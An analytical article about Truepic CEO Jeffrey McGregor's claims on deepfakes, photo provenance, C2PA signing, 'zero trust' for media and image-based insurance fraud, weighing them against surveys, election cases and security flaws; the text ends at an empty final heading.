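# Jeffrey McGregor of Truepic on deepfakes and trust

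## McGregor, Truepic and how a photo's origin is proved

Jeffrey McGregor is the chief executive of Truepic, a San Diego company that sells software for proving where a photo or video came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Since about 2017 he has argued in interviews, articles and talks that fakes will make people doubt genuine media as well. Much of his recent concern is with deepfakes, which are images, video or sound made or altered with AI to pass as real. His remedy is to prove what is real at the moment of capture, which is also what Truepic sells.

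Before Truepic, McGregor ran Dash, a mobile payments start-up for restaurants, until its sale to the booking company Reserve in early 2016, as he told Kaptur, a visual technology magazine. He had studied information technology at Rutgers and started a web agency there, according to IADAS's *Jeffrey McGregor*, a member biography. In autumn 2016 he joined Craig Stack, who had founded Truepic that year. Stack told Xconomy for *Fake Photo Blocker*, an article on the company's 2017 launch, that the idea came partly from his wife's matchmaking service, where some applicants' photos did not match the person or looked decades old.

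The main product today is Truepic Vision. A business sends a customer a request, the customer takes photos in a guided session on a phone, and the business receives checked images without sending out an inspector. Truepic also sells Lens, a package of code that other companies build into their own apps, and a service that signs media files. Most buyers are insurers, lenders and other firms that base decisions on customers' photos. Truepic (2021) named Equifax, Ford and TransUnion among more than 100 enterprise customers and partners in its funding announcement, and its later testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee added the insurers USAA and Jewelers Mutual. Truepic's *Introducing AI Analysis* describes the newest layer, which uses AI to read serial numbers and identify damage in photos that have already passed the checks.

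### Detection, watermarking and provenance

Detection uses software or a trained examiner to search the finished file for traces of editing or AI generation, then judge how likely it is that the image was edited or generated. It needs no cooperation from whoever made the image, which is a large advantage when a photo comes from a stranger. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm's briefing, shows a photo of minor car damage beside a version in which AI has made the damage worse. It lists detection software among an insurer's defences, along with simpler ones such as asking for several angles, an object that shows scale, and the original files.

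McGregor wrote in *Why you need to understand Visual Risk today*, a late-2025 article, that no detector works in real time, at scale and "with unquestionable accuracy". Visual Risk is his term for the ways digital images expose organisations to fraud. His claim is probably true, but the standard is very high. A detector that is usually right can still be useful to an insurer if it only has to pick out claims for a human to review.

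Watermarking puts a signal into an image when it is made. Google's SynthID, for example, hides a pattern in the pixels of AI-generated pictures, which matching software can find later. This helps only if the generator's maker adds the watermark, so the lack of one is little proof that a picture is real.

Provenance is a record of where a file came from and how it has changed. Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* likens the record to a "birth certificate" for a photo. The main open standard for attaching one comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and both the group and the standard are called C2PA. Truepic was a founding member, alongside companies such as Adobe and Microsoft. McGregor concedes in the same article that images often lose both C2PA records and watermarks as they move around the internet. C2PA records are lost more easily than watermarks because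 they sit in the file beside the pixels, so a screenshot doesn't copy them.

### One photo of a damaged car

Suppose a driver files a claim for a dented door, and the insurer sends a link to a Truepic session. The driver has to take a new photo inside the app and cannot upload an old one. The app checks the device, time and place and seals the file at once. Truepic calls this controlled capture.

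Proving a photo's origin starts with checking the device, because on a "rooted" phone, where someone has removed the manufacturer's restrictions, other software can feed a false image or location to the camera app. McGregor therefore recommends device attestation, in which the phone supplies evidence that its hardware and software are unmodified. The next step is to check the time and place. According to Digital Trends' *How a blockchain-based digital photo notary is fighting fraud and fake news*, Truepic's early system took the time from its own server, in case the user had changed the phone's clock, and compared the GPS position with nearby Wi-Fi signals and air pressure.

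The driver might also point the phone at a picture of somebody else's dent. This is called a rebroadcast attack. "What we saw early on were people taking photos of other photos," McGregor told Digital Trends. To detect this, Truepic tests whether the scene has depth and looks for moiré patterns, the ripples that appear when a camera photographs a screen. McGregor claimed "a high degree of accuracy" for the depth test but didn't give an error rate.

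Then the software computes a hash. A photo file is a long string of numbers, and a hash function converts it into a short one of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. Even a tiny change in the input gives a very different hash. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

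The hash goes into a record with the time, place and device, and the software signs that record. Signing uses a pair of keys, a private one that the signer keeps secret and a public one that anyone may have. In simplified form:

- h = Hash(photo)
- m = (h, time, place, device)
- s = Sign(private key, m)

Anyone with the public key can then run Verify(public key, m, s). It succeeds only if s came from the matching private key and m is exactly the record the signer signed.

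A public key is only a number, so the insurer also needs a certificate, a small file in which a certificate authority vouches that the key belongs to a particular signer. Truepic set up its own certificate authority for C2PA, using software from the security company Keyfactor. Speaking to Justin Hendrix for *Project Demonstrates Potential of New Transparency Standard for Synthetic Media* (2023), McGregor compared the arrangement to the SSL certificates that secure websites. Truepic, however, issues a new certificate for every photo or video, which McGregor said costs "fractions and fractions of a penny".

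When the photo arrives, the insurer's software recomputes the hash from the file and compares it with h. It verifies the signature on the record, then follows the certificate back to an authority on its trust list.

If the driver makes even one pixel very slightly darker, the recomputed hash no longer equals h, and the check fails. The driver can write the new hash into the record, but then the signature doesn't match the record, and making a new signature requires the private key. The driver can easily sign with a different key, but then the certificate won't be Truepic's. The remaining option is to delete the whole record and send a bare file, which leaves nothing to check. An insurer that accepts only photos from its own capture session will reject it, but on social media, where most pictures have no record anyway, a bare file looks normal.

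Harmless changes also break the check. A messaging app that compresses the photo changes its pixels, so the hash comparison fails just as it would after a forgery. C2PA deals with this by letting compatible software add a signed entry for each edit, so the file keeps a history. Anyone can alter a signed photo, but the alteration shows. McGregor's later phrase, "tamper evident", is therefore accurate, unlike Truepic's promise at the 2017 launch of photos that "cannot be altered, filtered or modified in any way".

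### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since the holder of a certain key signed it, but not that the photo gives an honest account of the damage. The signature would still verify if the driver had hit the door with a hammer, photographed a neighbour's identical car, or passed off last year's dent as last night's. Readable number plates and photos from several angles help the insurer detect a substituted car, but it still needs an investigator to detect deliberate damage.

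The time, place and device in the record are also only as reliable as the checks made before signing. In August 2026 the security researcher David Buchanan demonstrated that an attacker who gains full control of an Android phone can make its security hardware sign a fabricated image, even though the secret key never leaves the hardware. Google acknowledged the weakness but called a fix infeasible. Buchanan targeted the C2PA implementation on Android, but the same concern applies to any capture app that has to rely on the phone's security.

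Proof and detection are less distinct than Truepic's slogan suggests, because controlled capture also relies on detection. Sherif Hanna, then a Truepic vice president, told Wharton's Mack Institute that the future is "not about detecting what's fake, but rather proving what's real". The 2021 release has nearly the same line in its unsigned text, so the wording is best attributed to the company rather than to McGregor. Yet Hanna counted over 20 verification tests per photo, and Truepic (2026), announcing a partnership with a Canadian insurance portal, advertised more than 50 "integrity and fraud detection checks". The real advantage of controlled capture is that the app can check the phone's sensors and clock while the photo is being taken, which someone who receives only the finished file cannot do.

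### From blockchain notary to phone chip

The product McGregor first described worked quite differently. Lifehacker's *With This App, You Can Finally Trust Photos Again* (May 2017) introduced it as a standalone phone app and a would-be "digital photo notary". McGregor told Xconomy that each photo went straight to a Truepic server, which kept a copy and assigned a six-digit code. The code and a web address appeared on the picture so that viewers could compare it with the stored original.

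McGregor told Kaptur that Truepic hashed each image before sending it, tested it on the server, and wrote the hash and verified metadata to a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers share and nobody can rewrite unnoticed. He told Digital Trends that the process, from pressing the shutter button to sending the hash to Bitcoin, took "roughly 12 seconds". Bitcoin adds a new block only about every ten minutes, so the 12 seconds can cover sending the entry but not normally its confirmation.

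Neither interview is dated. The Digital Trends article had appeared by 13 February 2018, when Schonauer (2018) quoted and linked to it in *State of the Art*. The Kaptur interview is harder to date, but McGregor talks about everyday consumers using the app, which puts it after the launch in May 2017. He also treats work with manufacturers as something for later, which suggests a date before Truepic's partnership with the chipmaker Qualcomm. The notary language fits 2017 or 2018 as well, since Truepic (2018) was still calling itself a "notary for digital photos" in June 2018.

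In his undated interview, Hanna describes a digital signature added when a photo is taken and a record on a blockchain. He hopes for an open consortium because a proprietary technology "won't scale". By September 2021 that consortium existed, and Truepic was selling "secure camera technology" with cryptographically protected provenance. Its release did not mention a blockchain. Wu (2021), in *Welcoming Truepic to the M12 portfolio*, an investor's account from the same day, also describes hashing and sealing without mentioning a blockchain.

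A signed record is stored inside the file, and any C2PA software can read it without visiting Truepic's website. But McGregor had told Kaptur that blockchain was the breakthrough that made Truepic possible, in a world where it was "virtually impossible to rely on a single organization" to secure data. Someone who checks a C2PA signature relies on the signer, the certificate authority and whoever keeps the list of trusted authorities, and for Lens photos Truepic is the certificate authority. Truepic seems to have made verification less independent of itself in order to use a format that others would adopt.

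In 2023 Truepic, which had set out to certify real photos, began using the same technology to label synthetic media as well. With the studio Revel.ai, it released a deepfake video of the writer Nina Schick with a signed label disclosing that it contained AI-generated content. McGregor told Hendrix that "every piece of content generated on the internet should be signed".

The latest step is to sign photos on the phone itself. In Qualcomm's *Trust what you see*, from November 2024, McGregor discusses C2PA signing inside the Snapdragon 8 Gen 3, a processor for Android phones. The signing happens in the trusted execution environment, a walled-off part of the chip where other software has more trouble reaching the keys. In the 2018 design, the phone was only a "lens", and the image had to reach the server before Truepic could stamp it. Signing on the chip closes most of that gap, but it does nothing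 about the hammer.

### The main statements by date

Two of McGregor's appearances are less fully documented than the rest. The Next Great Thing's *Jeff McGregor, CEO, Truepic* (2023) is a 31-minute podcast episode, available as audio with show notes. The forecast on the show's page that over 90% of online content will be artificial by the end of the decade comes from the host's introduction, not from McGregor. Visual 1st's *Re-establishing Trust in Visuals* is an event listing for a panel on C2PA, watermarking and detection. It includes McGregor's biography but none of his remarks, and it probably dates from 2024, because it refers to a doubtful British royal photo. CNN also interviewed him in 2023 about trust in online media.

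| Date | Outlet | Main claim | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, at launch | Xconomy | A server copy and a code let viewers check a photo | News report |
| Probably 2017–18 | Kaptur | Verified, unaltered images can solve most trust problems online | Written interview |
| By 13 February 2018 | Digital Trends | Nothing seen on the internet can be trusted as it stands | Article with quotations |
| 14 September 2021 | Truepic | Distrust will spread to all digital media | Quotation in a press release |
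| 22 March 2023 | The Next Great Thing | Authenticating media is critical (host's summary) | Audio and show notes |
| 5 April 2023 | Hendrix | The tools for transparency exist, and platforms must now display the results | Edited transcript |
| 10 April, probably 2024 | Visual 1st | None recorded | Event listing |
| November 2024 | Qualcomm | AI is not the problem but has made a solution more urgent | Company blog interview |
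| Late 2025 | McGregor | Only secure capture can guarantee that pixels are authentic | Own article |

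## The "zero-trust" claim and the predictions about public life

Zero trust is a rule from network security. In older corporate networks, anyone who had logged in could reach most of what was inside, and so could an intruder who got past the login. *Zero Trust Architecture*, published in 2020 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the standard account of zero trust. Its premise is that "trust is never granted implicitly but must be continually evaluated".

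When a person or device requests a particular file or service, software called a policy decision point checks who is making the request and whether the device is in good order, and perhaps also the time and location. It then decides whether to allow the request, and a policy enforcement point opens or refuses the connection. The next request goes through the same process, even if it comes from the same person on the same laptop.

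Truepic applies the idea of zero trust to media most clearly in its 2022 newsletter *Image Fraud Threatens Marketplace Safeguards, Especially during Recession*. In it, Maggie Munts, a former Amazon manager who was then a graduate student at Columbia, wrote that the internet was "moving toward a zero-trust paradigm" in which synthetic media would be everywhere and look real. She argued that online marketplaces would therefore have to verify the images behind returns, refunds and deliveries. Truepic also uses the term this way in an unsigned text about its Lens software, for much the same reason.

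For NIST, zero trust is a policy that an organisation chooses for its own network, while for Munts it is a condition that the whole internet is drifting into. Others have since borrowed the term as a policy for media. An article from the World Economic Forum (2025) suggested applying a zero-trust principle to online information, and in March 2026 the research firm Gartner proposed "media zero trust". Pindrop, a security company, describes this as treating digital media as fake until someone authenticates it. That goes further than NIST's policy, under which a network refuses requests without credentials but doesn't treat the senders as impostors.

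McGregor doesn't seem to have used the phrase in his interviews or press statements, but he has made equivalent claims. In the early interview with Kaptur, he said that trust online was "quickly evaporating". In the funding announcement (Truepic, 2021), he predicted that distrust would keep growing, "ultimately casting doubt around the authenticity of all digital media". Jennifer Korn's June 2023 CNN report, *We no longer know what reality is*, quoted a blunter version: "When anything can be faked, everything can be fake."

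McGregor has not set out the reasoning formally, but it seems to go like this:

1. Convincing fakes become plentiful.
2. Detection cannot keep up with them.
3. People therefore begin to doubt genuine media too.
4. So a photo or video should count as evidence only once someone has verified it.

The fourth step is a recommendation, so it needs a defence of its own even if the other three are true.

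### How common fakes are

Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that half of the widely viewed content on the internet is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). His estimate could be well off, but even if the true figure were a tenth, people would be seeing fakes every day, which is all the first step requires.

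The forecast of over 90% artificial content by the end of the decade is bolder, but it comes from the show notes of The Next Great Thing, not from McGregor. The notes give no source for the number, and it would be hard to check. Their next sentence mentions Instagram and TikTok filters, so a smoothed selfie might count as artificial. The share of content that machines produce is also a poor measure of what people see, since a program can publish many pages that nobody reads. Gartner's forecast of more than 70% by 2027, which Pindrop also reports, has the same problem. Farid's estimate is more useful because it concerns content that people widely view.

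### Whether detection can keep up

The strongest statement of the second step in Truepic's own material comes from an investor, James Wu of M12, Microsoft's venture fund. He predicted in the Truepic announcement that detection tools would "fall flat" as forgers improved. Companies that sell detection tools have conceded part of this. Kevin Guo, chief executive of the detection company Hive Moderation, described the work to Korn as "an arms race", in which the company has to find each new way of making fakes and add it to its data. Another detection company, Reality Defender, gave CNN a Tom Cruise deepfake as a showcase, and its software rated the image only 53% "suspicious".

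Detection has become harder since 2023. In a July 2026 radio interview, Here & Now's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes*, Farid said that deepfakes had become good enough to evade tools he had made to spot them. The admission is more credible because it is awkward for him, as a co-founder of GetReal, which sells detection. But it also suits Truepic, which he advises.

Farid still has hope for detection, however. In a Scientific American interview, *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, he predicted that software would become good at detecting fakes in live video calls before it became good at detecting them in files. Someone faking a call has to generate every frame in real time, while the detector can wait five seconds and examine hundreds of them. A forger can work on a file all day before releasing it. Most of Truepic's business concerns files, so the second step is strongest there.

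Farid also said that the hardest part is keeping false positives low, meaning genuine items labeled fake. How much these matter depends on how common fakes are. Suppose a hypothetical detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine images. If 1% of images are fake, then out of 10,000 images it flags 95 fakes and 495 genuine ones, so about five in six of its alarms are false. If half of the images are fake, only one alarm in 20 is false, but one in 20 of the images it passes is fake, compared with about one in 1,900 in the first case.

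So as fakes spread, a clean result becomes less reassuring, even though a warning that a photo is fake becomes more believable. People who want to rely on a photo need the clean result, so the second step is mostly right for files.

### Whether doubt spreads to genuine media

The liar's dividend is the advantage a liar gains from being able to dismiss real evidence as fake. *2024 U.S. election deepfake monitor* (Farid, 2024), a list that Truepic hosts, gives a possible example. In January 2024, cameras filmed Donald Trump with what looked like bruises or blood on his right hand. When a reporter asked about it, Trump said, "Nothing. Maybe it was AI." Farid judged the picture unlikely to be a fake, partly because the marks are visible throughout a longer video.

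In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether such denials work. They ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had made insensitive or embarrassing remarks. In four of the experiments, the politician then either stayed silent or falsely claimed that the story was misinformation. In one version of the claim, the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more, and in the other, the politician blamed political opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

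The table shows how much each claim raised support compared with silence. The unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Political psychologists consider an effect of 0.2 medium-sized.

| False claim | Scandal in text | Scandal on video |
|---|---|---|
| "Nobody can tell what is true" | +0.17 | No significant effect in 2021 or 2022 |
| "My opponents are behind this" | +0.21 | No significant effect in 2021; +0.14 in 2022 |

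In the first experiment, the share of participants who opposed the politician after reading about the scandal fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. In the last experiment, Schiff and colleagues asked participants directly whether the politician had made the remark. About 44% believed so when the politician stayed silent, compared with 35% or 36% when the politician falsely claimed misinformation.

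The dividend is therefore real, but it fits McGregor's prediction poorly. It was largest for written reports, which people could dismiss as false long before deepfakes. A plain denial that didn't mention misinformation worked about as well, and the difference was not statistically significant. Claims of misinformation mostly failed against video, the kind of evidence that deepfakes are supposed to discredit.

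The video result may be out of date, though, because the experiments ended in November 2022, before most people had access to convincing AI video. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes already fell from 22% to 8% between the two experiments that used video, and the only successful denial of a video came in the later experiment. The researchers suggest that greater awareness might explain that denial, but so might the elections that had just taken place.

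McGregor's larger claim is that doubt will reach all digital media. Schiff and colleagues expected something similar but found that false claims of misinformation had no significant effect on trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a false claim than after an apology, but that may be because an apology confirms that the reporters were right. The study neither proves nor refutes McGregor's larger claim, because a single false claim in a survey is a weak test of a change that might take years, and trust was already low, at 23% to 33% among those who saw no denial.

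More recent cases show people dismissing genuine footage. Adam Rose, a fellow at Starling Lab, which researches provenance, described several for Poynter (2026). After federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, many commenters insisted that a video of an earlier encounter between Pretti and federal officers was AI. But one of Rose's examples didn't depend on AI. A White House press secretary flatly denied that Trump had confused Greenland with Iceland, although the remarks were on video.

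Politics may matter more than technology in such judgments. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines reactions to a recording that an Israeli news presenter posted in March 2024, supposedly of Sudan's General al-Burhan discussing an attack on civilians. Investigators found that AI had generated it, yet only 10.3% of the comments in the study raised that possibility. Most people who rejected the recording did so because its message clashed with their political views, and some believed it but reinterpreted it to fit their views. These commenters would probably have paid little attention to a provenance label, though commenters are not a representative sample.

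### Why a photo is not a login request

The fourth step depends most on the comparison with networks, and there the comparison fails. A company can demand credentials for every request because it issues them and controls access to its network. Nobody has that control over all photos, and most genuine photos carry no credentials. Rose notes in Poynter that Sony and Leica offer signed provenance on only a limited number of camera models, and that email and messaging apps may be unable to display it. An employee who is wrongly refused access can log in again, but a witness whose phone didn't sign a photo can't retake it.

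Wider adoption would help the people who sign, but could make things worse for everyone else. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as a probability, equal to one minus the chance that an unsigned recording is genuine. In a simplified version, let g be the share of all recordings that are genuine and s the share of genuine recordings that carry a signature, and assume that no fake has a valid one. Then the dividend on an unsigned recording is:

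D = (1 − g) / [(1 − g) + g(1 − s)]

Suppose 90% of recordings are genuine. If nobody signs anything, D is 10%. If people sign 90% of the genuine recordings, then out of every 100 recordings, 81 are genuine and signed, 9 are genuine and unsigned, and 10 are fake. An unsigned recording is now more likely to be fake than real, and D is about 53%. The number of fakes hasn't changed, but a politician caught on an unsigned recording can now claim much more plausibly that it is fake.

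Rose sees this as a benefit, because once provenance is normal, "its absence will warn audiences to be skeptical". That skepticism is reasonable when whoever made the recording could easily have signed it, but unfair to someone with an old phone or a photo from 2015.

The public also usually wants to know more than verification can establish. In early 2024, the White House was developing a way to verify its statements and videos cryptographically, according to another Truepic newsletter, *Will AI Jeopardize Global Elections?* Rose recounts that in January 2026, under a different president, the White House shared a picture of an arrested protester that someone had altered to add tears and darken her skin. A White House signature would have correctly identified who published the picture, but the picture would still have been misleading.

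A closer translation of zero trust to media would be less strict. NIST accepts that uncertainty cannot be eliminated, and its model uses several signals to set the level of confidence in a request. For media, this would mean giving an unverified photo less weight until other evidence supports it, such as a second camera angle or a witness. Farid did this with the video of Trump's hand.

The strict version of zero trust suits Truepic's customers. An insurer can reject every photo taken outside its own capture session, and the driver can usually take another one. Munts was writing about online marketplaces, which are in a similar position. But it is a mistake to extend a rule that works for companies that can control which photos they accept to the whole internet.

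### The Pentagon image

In May 2023, a picture that seemed to show an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media and set off a brief market sell-off. It showed signs of being AI-generated, and the authorities soon debunked it. McGregor told Korn the following month that it was "truly the tip of the iceberg of what's to come", and that "a lot more" AI-generated content would appear on social media.

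McGregor was right about the volume, if Farid's estimate is roughly correct. But his forecast had no number or date, and it was fairly safe in mid-2023, when image generators were improving quickly. He also said "we no longer know what reality is when we're online", which overstates what the episode showed. People quickly found out what had happened at the Pentagon because the authorities there could look for themselves. A fake about a private event with no witnesses would be much harder to correct.

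Farid was more measured in the same article. He called the task "mitigation, not elimination" and hoped to reach a point where a teenager in a basement could not swing an election or move the market by half a trillion dollars with one image.

### Elections

McGregor doesn't appear to have made a public forecast about elections. The remarks about AI muddling the 2024 presidential race in his Qualcomm interview are Qualcomm's narration. Truepic itself says, on the page that hosts Farid's list, that it is particularly concerned about how people will use deepfakes "to influence elections and sway voters". In Truepic's 2023 year-end newsletter, *Authenticity is the Word of 2023*, guest contributor Michael Chertoff, the former US homeland security secretary, warned that fakes might affect elections and also cause people to lose trust in true reports.

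In February 2024 Truepic and 19 other companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections. Signing shows that Truepic took the risk of deceptive AI content seriously, but it isn't a prediction that deepfakes would change an election result.

Farid's list gives some idea of what the fakes were like. It has 24 entries from February 2023 to late March 2024, so it does not cover the last seven months of the campaign. In eight entries, the makers disclosed that the content was synthetic. For example, an Arizona newsletter made a deepfake of the Senate candidate Kari Lake to warn readers about deepfakes. One entry is the apparently genuine picture of Trump's hand. Another, in which Kamala Harris seems to ramble drunkenly, may be a cheapfake, since Farid could not tell whether its maker had used AI or ordinary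 dubbing.

The most direct attempt to affect voting was a robocall in January 2024 that imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. Farid thought the imitation was poor. The state's attorney general identified two companies behind the calls within about two weeks, and the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in robocalls.

By December 2024, PolitiFact was explaining why AI had not defined the election. One reason was that prominent people could spread falsehoods without AI. Trump repeatedly claimed that illegal immigrants were being brought in to vote, and in October more than half of Americans said they were concerned about noncitizens voting. PolitiFact also cited research finding that AI-generated images spread less than traditional memes, although some went viral.

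None of this proves that deepfakes had no effect. The Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes* calls their influence on the 2024 election result difficult to quantify, which is fair, because we can't know what the result would have been without them. But there is little evidence that they swayed many voters.

"When you can't tell what's legitimate, you question everything," a campaign cybersecurity expert said in CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn* (2026), before the midterms of November 2026. McGregor had predicted much the same in 2021. Like his prediction, the remark is an opinion and does not measure what voters believe.

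## The business case: fraud and "visual risk"

Insurers and lenders used to send an inspector to look at a damaged car or a half-built house. Many now ask the customer for photos instead, and online marketplaces similarly rely on users' pictures. This saves time and travel, but a false photo can now cost the company money. McGregor proposes verifying photos as customers take them, so that the company keeps the savings without the extra fraud. This commercial argument doesn't depend on what voters believe. The pitch included both savings and fraud prevention by early 2018, when Digital Trends expected verified photos to reduce false claims, speed up honest ones and eventually lower premiums.

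### What Truepic reports about its business

In September 2021 Truepic raised $26 million from M12, Adobe, Sony's innovation fund and others. This brought its total funding to $36 million, according to Tech Brew's *Anti-deepfake company Truepic authenticates images, rather than detecting fakes*. Truepic claimed more than 100 enterprise customers and partners, and said its revenue had grown by over 300% in 2020. BusinessLIVE's *Truepic raises $26m in Microsoft-led funding round to fight fake images*, a Bloomberg story, linked Truepic's success to the rapid move to online finance during the pandemic. Neither Truepic nor the article gave the revenue in dollars, and a young company can quadruple its revenue with a few large contracts. Tech Brew also quoted McGregor's view that detecting manipulated media after capture "is not a viable path forward".

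The company's newer figures are larger. Truepic's *Photo and video authentication for faster decisions* claims over 100 million verified photos and videos, more than 300 inspection teams and an 80% completion rate. In a testimonial there, a Ford manager credits Truepic with cutting on-site inspections by 24%. Those inspections had taken 24 to 48 hours.

McGregor has lately pitched Truepic to shops and manufacturers too. In TechIntelPro's *Truepic Appoints Kerry Whorton Cooper to its Board of Advisors* (2026), he said they face "unprecedented pressure as AI-driven fraud accelerates". The main example is the phone-case maker OtterBox. Truepic's *How image authenticity is accelerating returns, warranty, and recalls* reports that the company authenticated images for more than 100,000 OtterBox warranty claims in under four months. In a separate sample of product recall claims, Truepic linked over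 2,000 fraudulent claims to eight rings and estimated that it had prevented $1 million in losses. It didn't give the size of the sample, so the fraud rate is unknown.

That works out at about $500 per fraudulent claim. If one claim in 100 is fraudulent and the checks stop half of the fraud, they save 0.01 × 0.5 × $500, or $2.50 per claim, before the cost of the inspection to the insurer or manufacturer. For a $15,000 watch, the same calculation gives $75. On small claims, much of the benefit probably has to come from speed, which is also the subject of the Ford testimonial.

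### The three layers

McGregor's fullest statement of the argument is his late-2025 article on visual risk, in which McGregor divides the problem into three layers.

| Layer | Attack | Defence that McGregor proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Generating or editing an image, reusing an old one, or photographing a screen or print | A new photo in a controlled app, with tests for flat surfaces and screen patterns |
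| Metadata | Changing the recorded time, date or location | Data from a phone that has passed attestation, which the app then seals |
| Device and environment | Using a rooted phone or modified firmware, or intercepting the file on its way | Device attestation, strong encryption and secure transmission |

The metadata attack needs very little skill. McGregor points out that iPhone owners can edit a photo's time, date and location from the photo gallery, and that hundreds of location-spoofing apps are easy to download. A recipient would see the new details and no sign that they had been changed.

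The layers depend on one another. McGregor describes how people falsify metadata and asks how to ensure that it is accurate, but he doesn't answer until the third layer. He calls device integrity the "first brick" of the framework. If a phone is compromised, the app will seal whatever location the phone gives it, even a false one.

McGregor is right to look beyond AI. He writes that one of the easiest ways to commit fraud is to reuse a genuine image, which a deepfake detector would correctly pass as real. But the three layers also match what Truepic sells, and the company calls its product category "Visual Risk Intelligence", according to TechIntelPro. In July 2026 Truepic published a guide for risk managers that presents the same framework, along with five common fraud techniques and five steps to respond to them. RIMS's *Visual Risk in the Age of AI* (2026), a professional society's summary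 of the guide, describes the third layer as the environment in which people capture and submit an image. None of the layers covers whether the scene in front of the camera is genuine.

### The insured ring

McGregor's main example is jewellery insurance. A fraudster running a location-spoofing app goes into a department store and photographs, say, a ring using the insurer's own app. The record places the phone at the fraudster's home, so the insurer believes the fraudster has the ring and issues a policy. Several months later, the fraudster reports the ring lost.

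This photo would probably pass the pixel checks, because the ring is real, three-dimensional and in front of the camera. Truepic also runs a reverse image search, Mounir Ibrahim told Homer (2022) in *How Can Insurers Authenticate Digital Images and Video to Prevent Fraud?*, but a new photo has no earlier copy to find. The false location is more likely to expose the fraud, because Truepic's early system compared the GPS position with nearby Wi-Fi signals, and the networks around a department store differ from those around a house. Device attestation may help less, because some spoofing apps work on an unmodified phone. A human reviewer might also notice the display case.

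If the location check fails, the later steps are much harder to stop, because the customer claims the ring is gone and there is nothing left to photograph. The insurer then has to rely on receipts, the customer's claims history and perhaps an interview.

Now suppose the fraudster borrows a friend's ring and photographs it at home. Every capture check should pass, because the pixels, time, location and phone are all genuine. The record is also accurate, since the ring was in that house at that time. McGregor writes that the shop photo "would prove possession", but the insurer also needs to know who owns the ring. Someone who buys a ring, photographs it and returns it for a refund leaves the same record.

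To catch this, the insurer could confirm the purchase with the jeweller or ask other insurers whether they already cover a ring with the same serial number. A picture of a receipt would be weaker evidence. Truepic's *Accelerating underwriting in jewelry and high-value property with authenticity and security* warns that AI tools can generate appraisals in seconds and that fraudsters can fabricate proof of ownership.

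Controlled capture still makes the fraud harder, because the fraudster has to get hold of a real ring instead of downloading a picture of one. The older kind of inspection had the same weakness, since a borrowed ring could have fooled a visiting inspector. Jewelers Mutual adopted Truepic Vision in 2019 to reduce "outdated and slower inspection processes", according to the announcement on PR Newswire.

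### Whether secure capture is the "only way"

McGregor writes that securing the capture process is "the only way to guarantee pixel authenticity and originality". "Guarantee" is too strong, because the app has to rely on the phone. *Signing Right Away* (2025) explains that signing software on an untrusted phone can confirm which pixels it received but not that they came from the camera's sensor. The paper proposes securing the whole path from sensor to signature in hardware. McGregor concedes much of this in the same article, writing that without secure hardware and software, "no amount of verification can fully guarantee authenticity".

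In September 2025, a user named Adam Horshack showed that people could use the multiple-exposure function of Nikon's Z6 III camera to bypass its authenticity check, as heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reported. Nikon suspended the service and, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*, revoked every certificate it had issued. But PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explained that owners who didn't sync their cameras with Nikon's cloud could still sign new images, and that online checking tools still accepted images from cameras with revoked certificates.

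Truepic should be able to respond faster to such a flaw, because its business customers receive photos through its own system, where it can block a suspicious phone. But Nikon's flaw was discovered because an outsider could buy the camera and test it, and nobody appears to have published an independent test of Truepic's checks. The company advertises the number of checks it runs, over 22 in 2019 and over 50 now, but an insurer would learn more from the share of false photos that pass and the share of genuine ones that fail.

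Marking photos at capture is also vulnerable to rebroadcast attacks, in which someone generates a picture and then photographs it. *On-Device Watermarking* (2025) calls these attacks "a potential major flaw" and suggests recording depth data or training software to recognise screens and prints. A screen leaves similar traces whichever AI model made the picture on it, and the paper argues that recognising screens and prints is a much narrower problem than recognising all AI-generated content. That argument supports McGregor's approach.

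However, the tests suit a ring, which has depth, better than an appraisal certificate, which is flat. Truepic's *Make faster claim decisions with virtual inspections* advertises a check that no digital screen is present, but it also advertises odometer reading, and many odometers are now digital screens. For these subjects, the software needs to determine whether a flat surface or a screen belongs in the scene.

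Some customers can't or won't use the app. In *Fund draws faster, without added risk*, Truepic offers borrowers a browser version, requires no login and lets them pass the link to someone else, such as a contractor. These options make the service easier to use, but a web page usually has less access to a phone's sensors and security hardware than an installed app. If a borrower passes on the link, the photographer may not be the customer.

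At a completion rate of 80%, about one request in five goes unfinished. It would be a mistake to treat those customers as suspects. Suppose an insurer sends 1,000 requests, 10 of them to fraudsters, and 200 people don't finish. Even if all 10 fraudsters are among the 200, the other 190 are honest.

Controlled capture doesn't help with old photos. After a fire or a theft, the best evidence of what someone owned may be a picture from years earlier, which a new capture session can't recreate. If the damage is still there, the insurer can also send an inspector or, as Debevoise suggests, hold a live video call in which an adjuster tells the claimant where to point the camera. A compromised phone could feed false images into either a video call or a capture app. McGregor's claim is therefore best read more narrowly, as saying that controlled capture gives the insurer much better evidence than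 a finished file when the subject still exists and the customer cooperates.

### What the loss figures measure

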